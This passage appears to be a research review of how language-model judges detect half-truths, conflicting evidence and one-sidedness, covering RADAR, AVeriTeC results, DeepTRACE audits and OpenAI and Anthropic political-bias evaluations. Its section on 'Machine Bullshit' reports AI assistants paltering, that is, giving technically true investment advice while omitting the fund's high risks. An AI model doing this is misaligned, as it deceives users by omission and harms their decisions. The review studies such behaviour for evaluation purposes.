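Tang and colleagues tested RADAR with the evidence from PolitiFact's articles, and then with the 20 passages per claim that a search program ranked highest in a collection of 41,952 documents. They compared it with systems including FIRE, which alternates between searching and judging, and D2D, a debate between fixed sides. All results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

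| Evidence | System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Half-true F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Step-by-step reasoning with TRACER | 78.5% | 68.0% | 60.2% |
| Given | HiSS with TRACER | 77.8% | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Given | RADAR, single agent | 68.7% | 62.4% | 51.1% |
| Given | RADAR, full debate | 83.6% | 70.8% | 61.1% |
| Retrieved | FIRE | 60.3% | 46.9% | 34.1% |
| Retrieved | D2D | 63.0% | 50.9% | 39.7% |
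| Retrieved | RADAR, single agent | 58.4% | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| Retrieved | RADAR, full debate | 77.7% | 63.3% | 56.5% |

When the evidence was supplied, RADAR was no better than TRACER at identifying half-truths. Its higher accuracy came mostly from identifying false claims. With retrieved evidence, RADAR's half-true F1 was 17 points above D2D's, and RADAR was the only system to beat the 75.1% from always answering "false". The results were similar with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and colleagues did not run TRACER on retrieved evidence, so these results don't show which of their two systems works better when the evidence must be searched for.

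RADAR's half-true F1 fell by less than five points when it had to rely on retrieval. The drop would probably be larger on the open web, because this search covered a fixed collection that comes with the benchmark. In a smaller test on 150 claims, half-true F1 rose with the number of passages, from 41.8% with one to 54.8% with five and 61.5% with twenty.

For Qwen2.5-7B with retrieved evidence, the paper gives the full breakdown of verdicts:

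| PolitiFact-Hidden label | RADAR: true | RADAR: half-true | RADAR: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (93) | 53 | 31 | 9 |
| Half-true (406) | 45 | 260 | 101 |
| False (1,501) | 29 | 251 | 1,221 |

Most of the claims that RADAR wrongly labelled half-true were false, so a reader would still learn that something was wrong with them, though not how wrong they were. Its errors on true claims are more worrying. It labelled 31 of the 93 half-true and nine false, so 43% of accurate and complete claims received an adverse verdict. Tang and colleagues attribute this problem to the debate, in which the Scientist can raise minor objections that sway the Judge. FIRE gave only 20 of the true claims an adverse verdict, but it labelled 155 half-truths as true, compared with RADAR's 45.

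It is also unclear how much the debate helps with half-truths in particular. In a test on 150 claims, 50 from each class, one agent had a half-true F1 of 60.0% and two had 60.2%. Overall accuracy was 61.3% with one agent and 64.0% with two, a difference of four claims. The second agent raised F1 for false claims from 70.7% to 81.5% but lowered it for true claims from 53.9% to 46.8%. Adding a Journalist and then a specialist in the claim's subject made accuracy worse than with one agent. Much of RADAR's advantage over a single agent in the main test may therefore come from no longer calling false claims half-true.

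The choice of roles made a clearer difference. With retrieved evidence, macro-F1 was 62.3% with the Politician and Scientist roles and 56.4% with the Advocate and Critic roles.

Tang and colleagues examined 50 of RADAR's mistakes and found that most had little to do with omissions. In 28 cases, the system overlooked a limit stated in the claim itself, such as a date, a percentage range or a restricted population. In another 15, it interpreted a key term differently from one round to the next.

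### Does the model infer the conclusion that readers draw?

Both systems rely on a model to infer what a claim implies, and a claim can imply more than one thing. One reader might conclude from the claim about utility bills that Obama's policies raised them, while another might conclude only that households were finding it harder to pay. Bush's record undermines the first conclusion but not the second, so the verdict depends on which one TRACER generates. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that TRACER assumes one coherent conclusion per claim and that real claims may be vague or have several.

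Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, propose scoring a claim by the inferences readers are likely to draw from it. A model would list these inferences, another component would check each one against the evidence, and the score would be the share that passed. Suppose the only established fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, but this wording leads readers to think that other countries may face an increase, which the evidence doesn't support.

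Chan and colleagues have not tested the proposal. Its scoring rule also has the weakness that Fox and colleagues found when they scored notes by the share of facts covered. If nine harmless inferences hold up and the one that readers care about does not, the claim still scores 90%. A separate verdict on each inference would avoid this.

The model may also invent a conclusion that few readers would draw, as Chan and colleagues warn. It could then find an omission that undermines this conclusion and call an innocent claim misleading. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested how well models choose what a speaker means by a question in context. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. A model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400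 difficult items, the best of 12 models was right 67% of the time, compared with 88% for the average person. They selected these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary items. The test also used questions from everyday conversation, not political claims.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its human evaluators agreed only moderately with the models about what short everyday texts implied, but the models rarely made up relationships and more often missed ones that people noticed. If that holds for political claims, a judge would miss a misleading implication more often than it would find one that isn't there.

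Yi tests five newer models on 2,216 fact-checked public messages, giving them a short description of the setting but not the fact-checkers' evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's account of how readers would likely interpret a message fully matched the reference in 91% of cases, and Claude Fable 5's did in 97%. The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled. F1 for omission or selective presentation was 27.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.3% for Claude Fable 5. F1 for messages that were not misleading was 17.9% and 39.3%, respectively.

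A recent model can often guess the conclusion from the claim alone, but it needs the evidence to decide whether an omission undermines that conclusion. The high match rates need some caution because a model drafted the reference interpretations before people checked them. The rates show that models agree with text that reviewers found acceptable, but nobody asked ordinary readers what they had concluded. The scores for messages that were not misleading are also unreliable because there were only 63 such messages.

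### Other domains and newer models

No independent group appears to have rerun TRACER or RADAR. The published tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and three small open models, all from 2024 or earlier. Newer models might make some of the methods' steps unnecessary. GPT-4o-mini's training data may also have included PolitiFact's verdicts on many of the test claims.

Tang and colleagues tested RADAR on AVeriTeC, counting the dataset's label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking as half-true. RADAR's half-true F1 was 23.8%, compared with 19.4% for D2D and 7.3% for FIRE. The AVeriTeC label is rare and covers more than omissions, which would lower any system's score, but the result gives little reason to expect RADAR's performance on PolitiFact claims to carry over.

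*What's Left Unsaid?* provides the best evidence from another domain. It tests materiality in news previews more directly, by having a model write down what a reader would understand from the headline and picture, and then what a reader would understand from the full article. The preview is misleading if the difference substantially changes the nature or implications of the event. This method needs no list of assumptions, but it works only where a full article exists. The test set has equal numbers of misleading and acceptable previews.

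| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard (Qwen3-VL-8B trained for this task) | 88% | 16% |

Reasoning made the small model flag far more previews, both misleading and not. For the large model, it increased false alarms without catching more of the misleading previews. The study attributes this to overthinking, in which a model treats a harmless difference between preview and article as serious.

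If only 100 of 1,000 previews were misleading, the large model without reasoning would catch 76 of them and wrongly flag 36 others. OMGuard would catch 88 and wrongly flag 144. Both would probably do worse on ordinary previews, because the test set contains only cases that two labelling models agreed on.

The study also replaced each model's own account of the two readings with one written by GPT-4.1. This raised the accuracy of the small untrained model by 13 percentage points but made almost no difference to the largest models. These models could already predict what readers would understand, and their remaining errors were in judging whether the difference between the two readings mattered.

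A simpler test with a 2026 model shows the same difficulty with false alarms. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, GPT-5.4 mini scored how misleading PolitiFact-rated claims were. It flagged 92.3% of those rated False or Mostly False, but also 47.8% of those rated True or Mostly True. Some of the latter flags may be justified, since two-thirds of these claims were Mostly True, a rating that often means missing context. The model distinguished the two ratings to some extent, with average scores of 0.369 for True claims and 0.545 for Mostly True ones on a scale from 0 to 1. But it gave only a score, so a fact-checker would still have to work out which omission, if any, had caused it.

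## Choosing a verdict when the evidence points both ways

A judge that has found and weighed the missing facts can still cherry-pick when it chooses a verdict. For example, AVeriTeC includes the claim "face masks cause hypoxia", which the evidence refutes for healthy people but qualifies for some patients with lung disease. Xu gave both points to a panel of three model judges, which answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel could have answered "conflicting", which is AVeriTeC's label for the claim.

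"Supported" and "refuted" are directional verdicts because they indicate which way the evidence points, while "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence" are non-directional. Xu counts it as an error when a judge gives a directional verdict on a claim with a non-directional label. A better search might supply missing evidence, but it would not have helped in the face-mask case, where the judges already had both points.

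"Refuted" may not be a bad answer here. It informs a healthy reader correctly, while "conflicting" might suggest that scientists are divided about masks in general. Neither label conveys the qualification about lung disease. Xu's error rates therefore measure how often verdicts differ from AVeriTeC's labels, and some of those differences might not mislead anyone.

### What happened in the AVeriTeC competitions

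In 2024, 21 teams competed to retrieve evidence for AVeriTeC claims and predict their labels. Ullrich and colleagues report that their prototypes had an F1 close to zero for the conflicting label. They also trained a classifier to pick out claims with that label, but it failed to learn the task, even when they gave the few conflicting examples extra weight.

Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, break down each team's score by the claim's correct label. A system got credit for a claim only if it chose the right label and its evidence was similar enough to the annotators'.

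| Team (final rank) | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI (1) | 64% | 73% | 12% | 19% |
| HUMANE (2) | 76% | 62% | 1% | 12% |
| CTU AIC, the team of Ullrich and colleagues (3) | 58% | 58% | 10% | 1% |
| Papelo (5) | 45% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| SynApSe (7) | 42% | 50% | 2% | 21% |
| Average of all systems | 36% | 32% | 6% | 6% |

Only about 113 of the test claims were conflicting, so the best score of 21% represents about 24 claims, and CTU AIC's 1% represents about one. The systems may have chosen the right label more often than these scores suggest, because a correct label with poor evidence scored nothing.

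Some of the zeros came from teams choosing not to predict the rare labels. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024), which describes Papelo's system, reports that with all four labels available, F1 for the conflicting label was 0.069 and overall accuracy was 41.5% on 200 development claims. Versions that could answer only "supported" or "refuted" were right on 70.5% to 72.0% of the claims, so the team dropped the other two labels. According to the organisers, ignoring the rare labels was a common strategy, and language models tended to choose those labels too often.

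The organisers also asked participants to give their own verdicts on evidence that the systems had retrieved. The published percentages imply that the participants called the evidence conflicting in 28 cases. The systems had also called it conflicting in 10 of these and had picked a side in 17. The sample is small and may include systems that never used the "conflicting" label, but it suggests that the systems often picked a side even when they had retrieved evidence for both.

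Later results give little evidence of whether systems have improved. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a new test set of 1,000 claims. Only 17 are conflicting, so getting one more of them right raises a system's detection rate by about six percentage points. A system that never used either of the two rare labels could still be right on 94% of the set. The winning system, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), rates its agreement with each of the four labels from 1 to 5 and picks the highest. Its overall score of 33% is almost no evidence of how it handles conflicting claims, because the set has so few of them.

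### How often newer judges pick a side

Xu's study focuses on this error. It uses 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which 150 have conflicting evidence, 35 lack enough evidence, and 100 have evidence that clearly supports or refutes them. The judges received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a poor search could not make them miss one side.

The prompt also encouraged the judges to choose the "conflicting" label. It listed four situations that call for this label, including cherry-picking, and instructed the judges not to label a mixed case "refuted". All three worked examples had "conflicting" as the answer.

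The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini decided by majority vote. It still gave a directional verdict on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%), though the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 26%. Xu then tested four newer models as single judges, with reasoning off or minimal. The table shows how often each gave a directional verdict on claims that should not have received one. Some of the figures for insufficient evidence come from the differences between rates that Xu reports.

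| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, insufficient | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36% | 48% |

VitaminC-Mixed is a set of 250 claims that Xu built from an older collection, including 100 with conflicting evidence and 50 with insufficient evidence. To create a conflict, Xu joined the versions of a Wikipedia sentence from before and after an edit, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. Some of these conflicts may therefore simply be updates, in which case a judge that followed the newer version would be right. Xu has not measured how many are. The set is useful mainly as a check on the ranking of the judges, which it does not confirm, since gpt-oss-120b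 did worst on AVeriTeC but best here.

The judges also picked a side when there was too little evidence for either. The panel did so on six of the 35 AVeriTeC claims with insufficient evidence (17%), close to its rate on conflicting claims. On VitaminC-Mixed, three of the four single judges made this error more often than they picked a side on conflicting evidence. The judges seem to underuse the labels for both conflicting and insufficient evidence, so an explanation that applies only to conflicting evidence would be incomplete. Xu mentions, but does not test, the possibility that training rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

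The error rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Xu instead used a neutral prompt that only listed the four labels with a brief explanation of each, the single judges gave directional verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting AVeriTeC claims. Error rates with an ordinary prompt may therefore be much higher than those in the table.

### Judges can often see the conflict when asked

A judge might pick one side because it missed the evidence for the other. To test this, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict or any list of labels. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quoted passage for each.

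GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a directional verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They reported two sides for only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly, so they were not just agreeing with the question. The other two models failed a condition Xu had set in advance. They recognised the conflict in little more than half of the claims they had themselves labelled conflicting, so the test was not a reliable measure for them.

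The question draws attention to both sides, so a correct answer does not prove that the judge noticed the conflict when it gave its verdict. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received its own list along with the original material and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a directional verdict on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 33 claims, and its list included such evidence for 23 of them.

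A model's probabilities for each possible verdict did not reveal the problem. In a run with gpt-oss-120b, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely options in any of the 57 errors. The prompt requires a short explanation before the verdict, and the model has already decided in that explanation which verdict to give. A system that estimates confidence from these probabilities, as RADAR does, could miss the conflict if its judge writes an explanation first.

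### What each remedy left behind

Xu tried several common remedies on the three-judge panel. In the first row below, the panel had no "conflicting" label and could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

| Method | Conflicting claims given a directional verdict | One-sided claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, majority vote | 88.7% | 95% |
| Four labels, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
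| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Directional verdict only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Structural check | 10.0% | 65% |
| Structural check and confidence of at least 0.90 | 6.0% | 56% |

**A wider label set** made by far the largest difference, but once the panel could answer "conflicting", it wrongly gave that answer for 17% of the one-sided claims.

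Voting sometimes suppressed the right answer. In 13 of the 27 errors with a complete set of votes, two judges outvoted a third that had chosen a non-directional verdict. In the other 14, all three judges picked the same side. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict prevented 13 of the 28 errors, but it also made the panel wrong on 11 one-sided claims it had previously judged correctly.

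A confidence threshold helped little because the panel was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its average confidence was 0.902 on the 28 errors and 0.933 on correct directional verdicts. A threshold of 0.90 prevented 12 errors but also withheld 13 correct verdicts. Claims below the threshold receive no verdict, which may be acceptable if a person can review them.

**The structural check** uses another model call to split the claim into parts and mark the evidence on each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If any part is mixed, the check changes a directional verdict to "conflicting". It caught 13 of the 28 errors but also flagged 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. One of these was the claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence overwhelmingly supported it, but the check marked a minor part as mixed and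 overrode the panel's correct verdict. When Xu replaced the panel with the check, accuracy on one-sided claims fell to 39%.

The structural check adds information that confidence lacks. Using both to identify directional verdicts on conflicting claims gave an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.694 for confidence alone. But the combined method was not a reliably better filter. When Xu compared it with a confidence threshold that let through the same number of directional verdicts, which one did better depended on that number.

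In the decomposition experiment, each judge first listed the evidence on both sides. The results were mixed for the four newer judges. The columns show rates before and after Xu added this step.

| Judge | Conflicting claims given a directional verdict | One-sided claims called conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 4% → 4% |
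| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 18% → 13% |

Only gpt-oss-120b clearly improved without a matching rise in other errors. The changes for Mistral Small 4 could be due to chance, as could the rise in false conflict labels for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer errors on the conflicting claims but wrongly labeled 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims as conflicting. It mostly used the label more often and did not get much better at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

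### False balance

Calling one-sided evidence conflicting is a form of false balance, presenting a question as open when the evidence favours one answer. It could make a plainly false claim look respectable. More than half of the claims in Xu's sample are conflicting, compared with 6.3% in AVeriTeC's original test set, so the sample makes this error seem less important than it would be in practice.

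Suppose the panel judged 1,000 claims with the same mix of labels as that test set and the same error rates. It would correctly label about 49 of the 63 conflicting claims, but it would also label about 149 one-sided claims and nine claims with insufficient evidence as conflicting. Its precision for that label would be 24%, or about 7% with the 2025 mix.

A judge can miss a fifth of the conflicting claims and still apply the conflicting label far too often overall, because there are many more one-sided claims for it to mislabel. This explains how the competition organisers could find that models overuse the rare labels while Xu finds that they underuse them. It also explains why teams gained by dropping the conflicting label, even though a system without it cannot report a half-truth.

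The strongly worded prompt involves the same trade-off. Xu's paper says in one passage that the neutral prompt produces fewer false conflict labels and in another that the strong prompt does. The published table fits the first statement. If that statement is correct, the strong prompt prevented 51 of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on the 150 conflicting claims and added nine false conflict labels on the 100 one-sided ones. In 1,000 claims with the original test set's mix, however, it would prevent about 21 errors and add about 79.

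Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts are used. A false label wastes some time if a fact-checker reads every claim marked "conflicting", but if the system publishes its verdicts, 79 false labels could do more harm than 21 missed conflicts. Similarly, Xu found that the combined filter has a clear advantage on AVeriTeC only if picking a side on a conflicting claim counts as worse than getting the direction of a one-sided claim wrong.

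### How reliable the labels are

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's conflicting labels being right. Xu, the study's author, began an audit of the labels but did not finish it. Two reviewers completed a practice round, using the same written rules to decide which of 20 claims should keep a conflicting verdict. One chose three claims and the other chose two, with no overlap. They agreed that the other 15 were not conflicting, but their overall agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.136).

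Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, but the result suggests that some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. One person separately reviewed the same claims and found nine too vague to be clearly true or false. Four gave no time period, and another four relied on undefined words such as "secure" or "unfair".

Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues introduce the AVeriTeC competition using the example claim that the United States "has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". The evidence points both ways because emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose in 2018. The claim's label in AVeriTeC is "conflicting", but a judge that took "previous years" to mean the decade to 2017 could defend "supported".

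Xu put each claim to each judge only once in the main tests, so the results may also vary from run to run. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a second hosting service with the same prompt and claims, 22% of its verdicts changed. It gave directional verdicts on 48% of conflicting claims on one service and 39% on the other, although a difference of that size could be chance.

Xu therefore offers no estimate of how often judges make this error on real-world claims. There is stronger evidence that a single label loses information some judges can provide. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could often quote both sides when asked, so a system could ask for the quotations separately and print them beside the verdict. A reader of the face-mask verdict would then see "refuted" together with the warning about lung disease. Xu has not tested such a system, and it would still need a way to leave out trivial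 counter-evidence.

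## Testing AI answers for one-sidedness

A political claim usually implies a conclusion, so a judge can test whether a missing fact undermines that conclusion, but a chatbot's answer may have no single conclusion. For example, if someone asks whether cities should ban cars from their centres, every point in the answer may be accurate, and any fault would lie in which points the answer includes and omits overall.

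A research agent, which searches the web repeatedly before writing a long report, also chooses its own sources. It can describe every page it cites correctly and still mislead because its searches found only one side. Checking the report against the cited pages, as Fox and colleagues checked notes against transcripts, would not reveal what the searches missed.

How balanced an answer should be also depends on the question. Not every question has two defensible sides, and people often ask for only one side. "Why should we ban bottled water?" is a request for reasons to ban it, so a list of those reasons is in one sense the right answer.

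### An audit of search tools and research agents

For DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues asked public AI search tools and research agents 303 questions through the tools' ordinary web pages. They scored one-sidedness on 168 of these, taken from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that presents both sides of contested issues. These ProCon questions lean toward one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

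An answer counts as one-sided unless it has at least one pro and one con statement. The judge, GPT-5 by default, classifies statements as pro or con by whether they agree with the opinion in the question. It also rates how confident the answer sounds on a scale of 1 to 5, and a one-sided answer that scores 5 counts as "overconfident". The results are for the products as of 27 August 2025.

| System | Type | Statements per answer | One-sided | Overconfident |
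|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Search | 10.5 | 48.7% | 29.5% |
| You.com | Search | 13.9 | 51.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | Search | 34.9 | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity | Search | 18.8 | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | Search | 12.0 | 90.4% | 70.7% |
| You.com ARI | Research | 39.1 | 0.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | Research | 141.6 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com Deep Research | Research | 52.7 | 63.1% | 19.6% |
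| Perplexity Deep Research | Research | 30.1 | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Research | 23.9 | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | Research | 36.7 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

With 168 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points, so Bing Chat and You.com are effectively tied. Longer research did not reliably produce more balanced answers. Perplexity's research mode was one-sided less often than its search mode, but Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper was one-sided almost twice as often as Bing Chat. The paper's text gives a range of 54.7% to 94.8% for research agents, which leaves out the 0% rate for You.com's ARI mode, and the paper does not explain that rate.

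Answers with a cautious tone could still be one-sided. Nearly all of Copilot Think Deeper's answers were one-sided, but none of those received the top confidence score.

### How far to trust the DeepTRACE scores

Venkit and colleagues write in their abstract that the judge has "validated agreement to human raters". They report two comparisons with people, each on 100 items. The judge's confidence ratings correlated at 0.72 with human ratings, and its decisions about whether a source supports a statement correlated at 0.62. They report no comparison for sorting statements into those that agree and disagree with the question, which is the step that determines one-sidedness.

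Deciding whether a statement supports the other side can be difficult. Venkit and colleagues present GPT-5 Deep Research's answer to "why should we not ban bottled water?" as predominantly one-sided. The text they reproduce argues against a ban throughout, but it mentions reducing plastic waste as the case for one and calls the environmental impact of bottled water "real" though relatively modest. If the judge counted either concession as a statement for the other side, their rule would class the answer as balanced.

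Long answers are especially sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose an answer is truly one-sided, but the judge has a 1% chance of assigning each statement to the other side. With 12 statements, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%. With 142 statements, about the average for GPT-5 Deep Research, it is 76%. Answer length could therefore explain part of that system's lower rate, but it can't explain why You.com's short search answers did about as well.

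The one-sidedness score also ignores whether a counter-argument has any support, so an answer can count as balanced because of an unsupported one. According to the same audit, 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's research reports had no support in any of the listed sources.

The score also does not show whether the missing side was lost in the search or in the writing of the answer. An auditor could find out by listing the arguments in the pages the system retrieved and checking which ones the answer left out. The auditor could then compare those pages with ProCon's own lists of arguments to see what the search had missed. This would apply enumerate-then-check to both stages, but DeepTRACE does not include it.

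### How OpenAI grades its own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published evaluations of political balance. Each company used a model judge to grade its own products.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

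OpenAI's grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, asymmetric coverage, and refusing to answer without good reason. Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one perspective or omitting others where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for only one side. DeepTRACE makes no exception for questions that ask for one side, so it would penalise a one-sided reply to "why should we ban bottled water?" that OpenAI's grader might accept.

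For each fault, the grader lists the relevant problems and assigns a score. It then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107 at worst. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common faults. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard also scored above zero.

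The grader was apparently GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested. OpenAI says it used its model answers to check the grader's scores, but it doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people. The test also excludes web search, where a model's choice of sources could make an answer one-sided.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political responses could be biased under this estimate.

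### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two responses and classifies the first as better, the second as better, or both as similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

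Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The judge rated two competitors' models above Anthropic's own. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

A model can do well on the paired test by writing two equally good one-sided answers. GPT-5's reports for and against banning bottled water might pass as a pair, even though DeepTRACE could count both as one-sided. The test measures whether a model treats the two political camps alike, but each user normally sees only one of the answers and may still miss the other side's arguments.

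Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, describe a separate score for acknowledging opposing perspectives. The judge rates each response from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Only ratings of 4 and 5 count as acknowledgement. Opus 4.1 scored 46%, Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. The score partly measures hedging, so a firm argument that fairly states one strong objection might not count.

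Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, is "substantially more likely" than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. If the scale is unchanged, this could mean that the model gives more counter-arguments, hedges more, or both.

The judges agreed with one another fairly well. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict as Claude Opus 4.1 for 94% of pairs (kappa 0.76) and the same verdict as GPT-5 for 92% (kappa 0.55). The second kappa is low relative to the 92% because most pairs were even-handed, so these two judges would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance, as calculated from the two figures.

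Anthropic adds that agreement was only 85% "in a similar pairwise evaluation with human graders", and concludes that models are more consistent than people. The 85% therefore appears to be how often people agreed with each other. Anthropic does not report how often the model judge agreed with people, which would be a better test of whether its verdicts are right.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one response only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. It also accepted pairs in which both responses were helpful but one had deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude marked such pairs down. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which judge graded it.

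### Agreement with people on true but misleading answers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a model judge with people on paltering, which the judge's instructions define as making technically true statements that intentionally omit key context. In one example, an AI adviser says that an investment fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks.

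Ten people decided whether the AI assistant was paltering in each of 30 conversations with users. The judge, o3-mini, matched the majority in 21 of the 30 cases (70%), with a kappa of 0.39. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%.

The human raters hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is read in the same way as kappa, was 0.11. One likely reason is that they read only the user's questions and the assistant's replies. Some of the assistants had received background information that the user never saw, such as a warning about the fund's risks, and without it the raters could only guess what a reply had left out.

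The judge matched the human majority in every conversation where at least eight of the ten people agreed. Liang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the judge is reliable in clear cases, but they do not say how many of the 30 conversations were clear. In a second study, they showed people the judge's verdict and reasoning first, and 92% of individual responses agreed with the verdict on paltering. They acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably influenced the answers. The 70% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the judge and a human majority agree independently.

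### Scoring one answer three ways

Suppose a chatbot answers the question "Should cities ban cars from their centres?" with these eight sentences:

1. Air quality improves when fewer cars enter the centre.
2. Pedestrians and cyclists face less danger.
3. Evenings become quieter.
4. Buses run faster on emptier roads.
5. Parking spaces can become parks.
6. Residents walk more.
7. Children can play outside more safely.
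8. Some disabled visitors would find it harder to reach the centre.

Seven sentences favour a ban and one opposes it. The answer passes DeepTRACE's rule because it has at least one statement on each side.

A second method measures each side's share of the coverage. Here the opposing side gets 1/8, or 12.5%. The answer would fail if an auditor required at least 25% for each side, but that threshold is arbitrary, and the share depends on how the writer divides the text into sentences. Sentences 2 and 7 both concern road safety, so merging them would raise the opposing share to 1/7, or 14.3%, without changing the content. Splitting the sentence about disabled visitors in two would raise it further.

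The third method is to compare the answer with a list of the main arguments. Suppose the auditor has listed six arguments for a ban and four against: access for disabled people, deliveries, the cost to commuters, and traffic moving to nearby streets. The answer includes all six arguments for the ban but only one of the four against.

| Method | Result | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides present | Pass | The answer has at least one opposing statement |
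| Share of sentences | 12.5% against | The answer spends little space on the opposing side |
| Share of listed arguments | 100% for, 25% against | Deliveries, commuters and displaced traffic are missing |

The third result is the most useful, because someone could use it to correct the answer. It also requires the most work, and a poor list of arguments would make the verdict unreliable. The list should leave out trivial arguments, since otherwise any short answer would fail.

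### When equal coverage would mislead

The same seven-to-one split can be right for another question. If someone asks whether face masks cause hypoxia, a chatbot might spend seven sentences explaining why they don't in healthy people and one on the exception for some patients with lung disease. The opposing side again gets 12.5% of the sentences. Giving each side four sentences would create false balance, while dropping the exception would leave out something those patients need to know.

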